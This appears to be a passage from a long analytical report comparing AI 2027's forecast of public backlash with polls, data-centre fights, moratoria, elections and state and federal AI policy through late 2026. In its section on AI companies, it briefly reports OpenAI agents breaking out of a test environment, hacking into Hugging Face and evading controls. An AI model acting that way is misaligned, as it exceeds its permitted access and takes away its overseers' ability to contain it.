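When Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain their view in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth cited effects on local quality of life, such as traffic and the loss of land, and a similar share cited economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the other objections were about AI itself. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

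Electricity bills rank much higher when a pollster suggests them. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, in which 67% gave rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centre construction and 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. About half were concerned about the local environment.

Gallup's other results suggest that the environment matters more than Milltown's ranking implies. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who weren't worried. The gap was only eight points for worry about the supply and cost of energy (73% to 65%). Worry about energy therefore explains little of the difference between opponents and supporters, perhaps because it is so common.

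The setting may also affect which reasons people give. A planning board normally considers land use, noise, water and traffic, and cannot rule on AI itself. Someone worried about AI's effect on their children's jobs therefore has a reason to talk about the water supply at a hearing, and hearing records could understate how much of the opposition is to AI. At a rally in Missouri, by contrast, a teacher named Clare Barclay objected mainly to what AI does to students and their future, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Data center protesters fill Missouri Capitol seeking a statewide construction moratorium* (2026).

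### Why a local permit gives residents leverage

People protesting against AI in Washington want the President or Congress to do something new, and the companies can carry on if the government does nothing. Residents opposing a data centre that needs land rezoned only have to keep the county from agreeing, because the developer can't start building until it does.

Opponents of a data centre also have only a few people to persuade, and those people are easy to reach. On a seven-member council, four votes are enough, and each member depends on voters who live near the site and may care about little else that year. An issue that ranks near the bottom of a national list of concerns can therefore decide a council election. OpenAI can ignore a few dozen protesters outside its headquarters, but the same number may make up most of the audience at a planning meeting.

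Delay also helps residents, because a developer has to pay for land, lawyers and reserved equipment while a case is undecided, and may give up before losing. In Virginia, Prince William County had approved zoning changes for a campus of up to 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield. After years in court, its supervisors voted in April 2026 to drop the appeals defending those changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses*. That ended one of the largest data-centre projects in the country without any new law.

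Opponents of data centres in Missouri have had more success in local politics than in state politics. In September 2026, about 200 people filled the Capitol rotunda to demand a statewide moratorium. Lawmakers had cancelled a hearing on data centres planned for the same day, the governor was promoting the industry, and the legislature had not passed anything. But voters in the town of Festus had already removed council members who favoured data centres.

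Local groups also find it easier than national campaigns to work across political lines, since they need to agree only about one site. Humans First, a right-wing nonprofit, called a national day of action for 18 July 2026, aimed at 120 projects in 37 states. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes dozens of people turning out in heavy rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and a movement in which left and right protested together. International Business Times' *AI Data Center Backlash Grows as Philadelphia Protesters Demand Moratorium* (2026) reports 142 protests in 42 states that month. An average of only about 70 people at each would add up to 10,000, the number of protesters in AI 2027. That many people may therefore already have protested within a single month, though they were spread across the country and mostly objected to data centres.

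The leverage is limited because a town can refuse a new building but can't switch off an existing one, and a developer can take the project elsewhere. Evan Sutton, an activist in Seattle, expects a ban there to send developers to the rest of the county, and a county ban to send them to other parts of the state, a pattern he called "whack-a-mole" in Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'*. This is why hundreds of people at 19 events asked for a ban across Washington state, even though Seattle had already stopped construction. A state can also take the decision away from its towns. Above all, a permit gives residents no say over what a company does with the computers it already has, so nobody in AI 2027 could have used one to stop Agent-4.

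### Cancelled projects and moratoria

Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, tracks disputes over data centres. According to Halper and colleagues, it found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. International Business Times reports that Data Center Watch counted 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The number of local groups fighting data centres doubled in a year to nearly 400.

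The count is a good measure of how common disputes have become, but a poor measure of lost construction because it includes delayed projects that may still open. The dollar values come from developers' plans, some of which would have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity. The average project in the count was worth about $3.3 billion in 2025 and $1.7 billion in early 2026, so opposition seems to have spread to smaller sites. International Business Times also describes the 75 projects as roughly equal to the total for all of 2025, which conflicts with the figure of 48, though Data Center Watch may have found more 2025 cases later. The rate in early 2026 was several times higher than in 2025 under either total.

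Some cancellations are easy to trace to a local decision. The developer Tract, for example, withdrew a $14 billion proposal in Arizona after local authorities blocked the rezoning it needed. Other cancellations have several possible causes, and companies have little reason to disclose which mattered most.

Moratoria go further than single refusals because they stop applications in a whole area for a time. Their spread in 2026 was quick:

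- In Maryland, 13 of 24 counties had adopted one, according to International Business Times.
- Seattle became the largest American city to halt construction in June. Spokane and Pierce County, which includes Tacoma, followed.
- Maine's legislators passed a bill in April to block new data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts until the autumn of 2027. It still needed to get past the governor.
- In New York, Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, reported the passage of a statewide moratorium in June. By July, Governor Kathy Hochul had imposed it on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, according to Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*.

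The Annenberg Public Policy Center noted that Texas had also paused permits for large data centres by the summer. Texas is conservative, so moratoria are evidently not confined to liberal states like New York.

A moratorium is temporary, and officials can use it to write rules under which construction resumes. Many proposals for tighter rules also fail. State legislators introduced 238 bills on data centres in 2025 and passed 40. Whether this opposition slows AI depends on how easily companies can build elsewhere. For a forecast of public behaviour, it matters more that people who rarely name AI as their top issue in national polls have persuaded elected officials to stop construction the industry wants.

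### Attacks on people and property

In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, on suspicion of having attacked the gate of Sam Altman's home. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, reports that he had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether the shooting was connected to Altman. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them.

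Nolan's article reports arrests and allegations but no convictions. Only one suspect had a reported motive connected with AI, so these cases are weak evidence of wider public opinion. Yitz's alternative timeline includes this kind of hostility, in the form of a popular meme that promotes killing a tech chief executive, whereas the AI 2027 passages on public anger are about polls, protests and politics.

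One person's violence can affect a movement that had no part in it. After the attack on Altman's home, some people online blamed those who warn that AI could cause extinction, and the groups Pause AI and Stop AI faced questions about the attack.

### Whether protest changes votes

The best-known evidence on violent and peaceful protest comes from the American civil rights era. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, as a natural experiment, since rain keeps people off the streets regardless of their politics. He estimated that the violence moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in that year's election. The range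 is wide, and riots in many cities are very different from an attack on one house. But news coverage shifted from civil rights to disorder after violent protests, and coverage of AI could shift in the same way if attacks became frequent.

Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, has predicted that data centres will set off a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of that movement's first big day of rallies, 15 April 2009, by comparing places where it rained that day with places that had the same chance of rain but stayed dry. Dry places had larger rallies, stronger local movements afterwards and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, and members of Congress from districts with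 large protests later voted more conservatively.

That effect may differ in size for AI protests. Tea Party supporters had an obvious party to vote for, whereas politicians from both parties now criticise data centres. Extra protesters might therefore change who wins a primary or a council seat without moving votes from one party to the other. The day of action on 18 July 2026 would allow a similar study, because it took place in many states at once and it rained on at least one of the rallies. The most useful outcome to measure would probably be whether councils in the dry places later refused more permits.

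## How far public sentiment changes decisions by governments and companies

Residents have some power over data centres because local officials must approve them, but training a more capable AI model needs no such approval. In *AI 2027*, the White House therefore only has to placate the public while it continues the AI race. Decisions from 2025 and 2026 support this account of the White House, but support it less elsewhere. Congress blocked something the AI industry wanted but passed little that the public wanted, some states defied the industry, and AI companies slowed down mainly after their own systems had misbehaved.

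### Who usually gets their way

Political scientists use the term responsiveness for the degree to which decisions follow public opinion. The best-known evidence that the American government is not very responsive comes from Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. They then estimated how much support each had among people on middle incomes and people near the top, and which major interest groups were for or against it. With every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their main result is

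$$P(\text{adopted}) = a + 0.03\,C + 0.76\,E + 0.56\,G$$

where $C$ is support among average citizens, $E$ is support among the affluent, $G$ is the balance of interest groups and $a$ is a constant. If the affluent and the interest groups stay where they are, going from the least to the most popular proposal among average citizens raises the chance of adoption by only about three percentage points. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", while economic elites and business groups have a lot.

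The word "independent" matters because rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185. The rich got the outcome they wanted on 53% of those, and the middle class on 47%. The model explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

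Gilens and Page called some of their critics' objections sensible in a reply on Election Law Blog, but stood by their result. They had already argued that citizens who get what they want only when the rich agree have "democracy by coincidence". This seems right as a claim about influence, but someone who only wants to forecast policy may not care why the public gets its way.

A less disputed finding is that policy change of any kind is hard. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

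In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied corporate takeover rules in several countries. He argues that business usually wins while an issue is technical and voters ignore it, because politicians defer to firms' expertise and nobody punishes them for it. Once many voters care, politicians have a reason to defy business, and lobbying becomes much less effective.

Gilens and Page's model predicts that a large majority for AI regulation will have little effect on federal policy in the US unless the affluent or organised business also want it. Higher earners are the least hostile to AI, and most technology lobbyists want light rules. However, opposing interest groups offset each other in the model, and the AI industry is split. Anthropic has funded a campaign group that favours regulation, while OpenAI's president has funded that group's main opponent.

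Hardly anyone names AI as the country's top problem, but many people care about a data centre near their home. If Culpepper is right, the industry should lose on data centres and win on technical matters such as which models a safety law covers and who audits them.

### What the public wants

Most Americans in the September 2026 poll for CBS News wanted AI slowed rather than stopped. More wanted the government to restrict it than to promote it, as in CBS News' March survey. They tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, but wanted the companies and the government to share the job.

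In a second poll that month, an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The table compares these results with answers from the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, as reported by The Pulse of NH.

| Answer | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
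| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI (ABC and partners) | about 66% | 80% | 54% |
| Opposed to a new data centre in their community (ABC and partners) | 72% | 81% | 58% |

Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but most Republicans give the same answer. Other pollsters found similar majorities with different wording. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a May poll for Fox News, 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Like other ratings, that figure doesn't show that voters would choose candidates based on the issue.

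Competition with China is the main argument against slowing down, and polls differ on how well it persuades people. Most respondents to a CBS News poll said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that slightly under half of the AP-NORC sample considered competition with China a highly important aim for government AI policy. About eight in ten said the same of protecting workers and of keeping AI under human control. People seem to accept the argument about China when a pollster raises it, but they care more about other aims.

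Neither party has gained much from this discontent. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In the October poll, the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, and 49% trusted neither. The parties had been roughly level in April, so the Democrats may have gained a little. A voter who wants slower AI but trusts neither party has no obvious way to reward a politician for slowing it down.

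"Slow down" is also a vague demand. An outside audit, a delayed release and a national ban on new data centres would all slow something down, and pollsters rarely ask which of these people want or what they would give up for it. This makes it easier for officials to placate the public, because they can present almost any measure as a response.

### The White House

Trump has resisted most of what these majorities ask for. In December 2025 he signed an executive order against state AI laws, five months after the Senate refused to block them. Under the order, a Justice Department task force would challenge state laws in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national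 standard". Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the weeks before the midterm elections he was still promoting data centres, which two-thirds of Americans opposed.

Trump made one concession, a voluntary accord that the heads of several AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election. It calls for internal and external reviews, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). Trump presented it as a "constitution" with which the companies would police themselves.

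The accord is fairly close to what happens in AI 2027, where the White House also offers the public something that doesn't restrict AI development. But Kokotajlo and colleagues expected officials to be responding to fear about jobs. The accord, which came after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, responds to fear of AI getting out of control.

The accord does not seem to have calmed public sentiment. In an AP-NORC poll that finished the day before the signing, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. A poll by ABC News and its partners that began ten days after the signing found 30%. Because the pollsters used different panels, a small improvement is possible, but there is no sign of one.

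Several motives could explain the accord. Its date fits both a president worried about the midterms and a response to the summer's incidents, and its voluntary form fits what much of the industry prefers. If the election was the main motive, the White House will probably lose interest in the reviews during 2027. If the incidents were, the White House should start asking to see the results, and records should show that negotiations began after July. The published facts are not enough to pick one motive, but the incidents probably explain the timing better than public opinion does, because AI had been about as unpopular in the spring, when Trump offered nothing similar.

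Trump's chip policy suggests that rivalry with China, his stated reason for resisting regulation, is not the full explanation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A president who cared only about staying ahead of China would be unlikely to approve these sales. Lobbying explains both the chip sales and the resistance to regulation.

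Trump also pays a low price for ignoring majority opinion. He can't stand for a third term, and his core supporters are satisfied. In the October poll, 80% of "MAGA Republicans", who make up about six in ten Republicans, approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. That implies approval among all Republicans of about

$$0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 49 \approx 68\%$$

even though 54% of Republicans think the government regulates AI too little. Many of them evidently want stricter rules and still don't hold the lack of rules against him. For the White House, then, AI 2027's account holds up well: the President knew about the discontent, offered a gesture and carried on.

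### Congress

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, against the wishes of much of the technology industry. Few voters were thinking about AI at the time, so although the vote looks like a win for public opinion over lobbying, it fits poorly with Culpepper's theory that business loses when the public pays attention.

State officials probably mattered more than voters. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had objected to losing their power to legislate, and senators hear from them directly. The vote count also exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. If voters had been the main influence, the senators who changed their minds should have received a surge of calls from constituents first, and supporters should have been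 slow to revive the idea. But *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a new attempt that November.

By June 2026 the idea had returned in a milder, bipartisan form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July they introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

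The midterms led to changes in the bill before any change in the law. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that the new version includes audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Culpepper would expect business to win on technical details like these, but the industry is losing ground on them.

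Party control explains the changes better than a shift in public opinion does, since most people already wanted more regulation when Trahan co-wrote the earlier version. Her party then won a majority in both chambers in November. If opinion were the cause, Republicans who kept their seats should be moving in the same direction, but Obernolte, one of them, had not signed on to the changes by the end of the month.

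A majority is still not enough to pass a law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means

$$67 - 56 = 11 \text{ Republican senators and } 290 - 259 = 31 \text{ more votes in the House}$$

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the industry-backed group Leading the Future, said after the election, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Public support of 66% therefore has little effect unless it is strong in the states of the few senators who hold the deciding votes.

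Rivalry inside Congress is another obstacle. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which can draft bills but has no power to advance them.

Legislation moves more easily when business and the public both gain. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats and their allies held 47 seats in the outgoing Senate, so at least 26 Republicans voted in favour. Developers want easier permits and voters want lower energy bills, which is the kind of agreement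 that Branham and his co-authors found behind most policy. Because both groups gain, the vote doesn't show whose wishes influenced the senators.

In one forecast, a fictional scandal also does more than months of polling to build support for limits on chip exports. In November, Nvidia's chief executive admits an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Within weeks, the leaders of both parties in the House back adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The bills already existed, so the scandal mainly makes them a priority.

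Congress has so far found it easier to reject what the industry wants than to pass what the public wants. Rejecting the industry's proposals and failing to pass the public's both leave the law unchanged, which is consistent with the general difficulty of changing it. The Congress in AI 2027, which issues many subpoenas but passes no law limiting AI, closely resembles the real Congress of late 2026. Senator Ed Markey promised that technology companies would need to "plant new forests" to print the subpoenas. But the scenario doesn't include a change in which party controls a bill's contents, and voters have had most of their influence through such changes.

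### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules, while Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter ones.

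| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, with two races still uncalled | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. Close races are better evidence. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of them, and about 73% of the groups' spending in those races went to the losing side. Much of this money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so White's figures are only a rough guide to the influence of AI groups.

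The AI industry's most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI groups lost.

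A national swing to the Democrats is enough to explain the results, without assuming that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats did better than Republicans with help from either network, and several Republicans backed by Public First lost even though Public First was on the popular side of the argument. In the Republican polling firm's survey that Mills describes, only 1% of respondents said AI had driven their vote.

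Voters were much clearer when they voted on the industry directly, siding against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that 21 of the 41 were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, so the count overstates how much construction they will stop. Still, few industries lose so consistently, and politicians will have noticed.

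Alex Bores's defeat is the best evidence for the power of industry money, but that evidence is limited. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million to help him, so he didn't lose simply because one AI group outspent the other. Negative advertising may work better than positive advertising, or he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. A primary in upper Manhattan is also weak evidence about the rest of the country.

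Even so, his defeat could discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, which would matter more than the loss of one seat. If it does, ambitious politicians should introduce fewer or weaker state bills in 2027. The November results are evidence against this, because Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) argues that the AI groups changed tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. According to Sledge's figures, relayed in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, the two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. If public dislike of the industry had caused this shift, Public First should have kept spending on the general election, since its position was popular.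 But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks largely withdrew. Leading the Future says money has more effect in primaries because voters know less about the candidates, an explanation that fits both networks.

Campaign spending has not reliably won politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, one of the main Democrats it helped, called for "federal guardrails". Both sided with most voters over a large donor, which is some of the better evidence that public opinion matters. How they act in office will be stronger evidence, because a candidate can support regulation in general and still oppose every particular bill.

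### The states

Two Democratic governors faced similar choices about AI laws in May 2026 and decided differently. In Connecticut, Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto. In Colorado, Jared Polis signed a law that replaced the state's 2024 AI Act and mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

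Public opinion can't easily explain the difference, since nothing suggests that people in Colorado care much less about AI. Colorado rewrote the law while facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, before any court had ruled. But legislators had already postponed the act in 2025 after complaints from business, so the lawsuits may only have added to existing pressure. If federal pressure was decisive, other states that the Justice Department sues should also weaken their laws. States with smaller technology industries should keep theirs if the decisive pressure came from Colorado's businesses.

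Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he plans to reintroduce it. Fiefia says states are acting because Congress has not.

Texas comes closest to the scenario's pattern of placating people while continuing as before. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. A campaign group then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic system, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and beat him in November.

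Abbott's defeat points to a weakness in placation that AI 2027 leaves out, which is that an opponent has an incentive to check whether a concession is real and to tell voters if it isn't. The scenario's White House faces less of this risk because it makes its offer in August 2027, more than a year before the next national election. The defeat doesn't prove that placation fails, since Abbott might have lost by more without the announcement and Democrats did well across the country.

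States were more responsive than Washington, though still selective. By CCIA's count, they enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%. Data-centre bills, which dealt with a more visible issue, did slightly better, with about 17% of that year's bills becoming law. This fits Culpepper's theory only loosely, because some of the data-centre bills were probably meant to attract the industry. Democrats will govern 30 states from 2027 and have gained full control of six more, so the next round of state laws will show what officials do when they have both public support and the votes.

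### The companies

Public opinion has not given AI companies much commercial reason to slow down, because people have used AI more while approving of it less. The companies still slowed down at times in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused more of its work in September after another of its agents evaded its controls. It also cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

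The incidents explain these decisions better than the polls do. AI had been unpopular since 2023, but no leading company had paused because of that. OpenAI's pauses came within weeks of specific failures and applied to the kind of system that had failed. The public had never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI can't have been reacting to complaints about it.

Publicity may still have contributed, since the incidents soon became news and OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public, a plan it later postponed. If a company paused even after failures it had kept secret, that would suggest it was mainly concerned about safety or legal liability, while reputation would be the more likely reason if it paused only after failures that reached the news. Outsiders would need internal incident logs to distinguish these cases, which is one practical argument for the reporting rules in Trahan's bill.

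Competition limits how far a company will go alone, because a company that stops loses ground to rivals that continue. This may be why leaders of AI companies have called for an industry-wide slowdown and government rules. They could also be trying to burden competitors. A company would be more credible if it kept supporting a rule after learning that the rule would hurt it more than its rivals.

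Employees have more direct influence than the public. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he withdrew after the Bores race, amid what NDTV Profit describes as "massive pushback" from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI needs its employees, and they can work elsewhere, whereas a member of the public who dislikes the company can do little more than cancel a subscription. AI 2027 depicts this accurately, since protests by OpenBrain's employees save its chief executive's job before the 6–4 vote.

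The public may have influenced OpenAI's staff, who read the same news and have friends and relatives with opinions about their work. This influence is slow and hard to measure, but it could affect a company's decisions more than a fall in its net approval. A survey of employees who objected to the donation could ask whether they were worried about the industry's reputation or disagreed with the group's policies. None of the companies' decisions in 2026 shows that public dislike alone changed what a company did. Evidence of that would be, for example, a company giving up a profitable but unpopular product when no incident, lawsuit or staff revolt had forced it to.

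## Whether a backlash would come in time to slow AI

AI companies may find public dislike harder to ignore as AI disrupts more people's lives. Some critics of *AI 2027* expect fast AI progress to provoke enough resistance to slow that progress. *AI 2027* forecasts that the decisive year will be over before resistance has much effect. Whether a backlash comes in time depends on how long the fastest phase lasts, how much AI the public encounters beforehand, and how much AI's funders need the public's consent.

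### Why progress might slow itself down

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues that AI progress regulates itself, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. He posted the essay on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, on 7 April 2025, shortly after AI 2027 came out. He describes several kinds of friction that increase as progress speeds up. The one he considers weakest comes from company growth. A company with a suddenly popular product has to hire people for reliability, marketing and legal work, then more people to manage them, and large product companies tend to be worse at research.

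Computing power is a tighter constraint. Leicht thinks the computing available in 2027 was mostly settled by 2025, because chip factories and power supplies take years to build. As AI becomes more useful, more of that fixed supply goes to running it for customers and less remains for developing the next model. If an AI agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as much, it needs four times the computing. Leicht doubts that efficiency gains of about threefold a year can keep up with this growth, especially because customers with a lot at stake will want the best model rather than a cheap one.

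Leicht expects people to be angrier the faster AI spreads, because institutions will have less time to adjust. He compares weaving, which machines took over so suddenly that there were violent uprisings, with farming, which changed slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other work. He thinks it extremely likely that the Trump administration, given its promises about jobs, would crack down on AI. If it didn't, the 2028 Democratic candidate or the state governments could win votes by cracking down instead. A crackdown would reduce deployment, which would slow development.

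This argument works only if companies have to deploy what they build. Leicht thinks they do, because AI developers will soon be asking for sums equal to sizeable parts of major countries' GDP, and investors will want to see AI working in the real economy before they pay. He concedes that AI might loosen the constraints by improving chip manufacturing or helping governments manage the transition. He also admits that people who expect AI to greatly accelerate AI research may not find his model "particularly persuasive". AI 2027 predicts such an acceleration, so the argument about the public depends partly on a technical disagreement.

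Leicht doesn't estimate how long the delay would be. He refers instead to a law of physics under which friction grows in proportion to the load. Kokotajlo and colleagues think economic obstacles cause a roughly constant percentage loss. When the writer Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17%, they replied that the computing behind the largest AI grows about fourfold every year. At that rate, growth makes up for a 17% cost increase in

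$$\frac{\ln 1.17}{\ln 4} \approx 0.11 \text{ years}$$

or about six weeks. To delay AI by a whole year, opposition would have to cut the computing for the largest models to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Opposition of constant strength is unlikely to manage this, but opposition that keeps growing along with AI might.

### The year behind closed doors

Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that Leicht's frictions are "real and important", but they expect AI research to speed up so much that the decisive phase takes only about a year. Most of that phase would happen inside the company, before AI had spread much further than it had by 2025. They think private demonstrations would keep investors funding the company for that long, citing Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. They assume companies would have more freedom to choose what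 to release, but not that they would keep everything secret.

A year is very short for politics. A fast phase of five years would include at least two national elections, and Leicht's backlash would have time to work. Steve Newman, another critic, doubts that the phase could be as short as a year. The AI 2027 team estimated that it would take about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence without AI's help, and Newman reads the forecast as requiring research to go about 250 times faster. He invokes Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest parts of a job come to dominate the total time. If a share $f$ of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes 250 times faster, the hundred years become

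$$T = 100\left(\frac{1-f}{250} + f\right) \text{ years}$$

This is about five months if everything speeds up, about 17 months if 1% of the work stays at its old speed, and more than five years if 5% does. A small bottleneck could therefore give the public time to react.

Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that an AI better than the best human researchers would leave no tasks that only people could do, so any serious bottleneck would have to be computing power. If he is right, opposition to data centres matters more than AI 2027 suggests, because it is the only common form of protest that can limit computing power.

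The idea that the public sees little in advance fits the first half of 2027 in the scenario better than the second half. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, and by October AI is doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. A backlash follows this wide deployment, much as Leicht would expect. In the race ending, the backlash changes little because OpenBrain is by then only months from superintelligence.

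Safe Superintelligence is also a weak example of how companies would raise the money. Its valuation is an estimate of what the company is worth, not the cash it has received. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's tally of capital spending, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about 24 times the start-up's valuation. A private demonstration might satisfy a few venture capitalists, but these four companies have to publish their results every quarter.

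Their shareholders do want proof, as Leicht predicted. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in one day in October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares dropped about 7%, after a year in which it spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in. Investors were worried about Google's slowing search business and the cost of AI, but Chittum doesn't mention public hostility among their concerns. So far, investors seem to depend much more on paying customers, including those who dislike AI, than on public consent.

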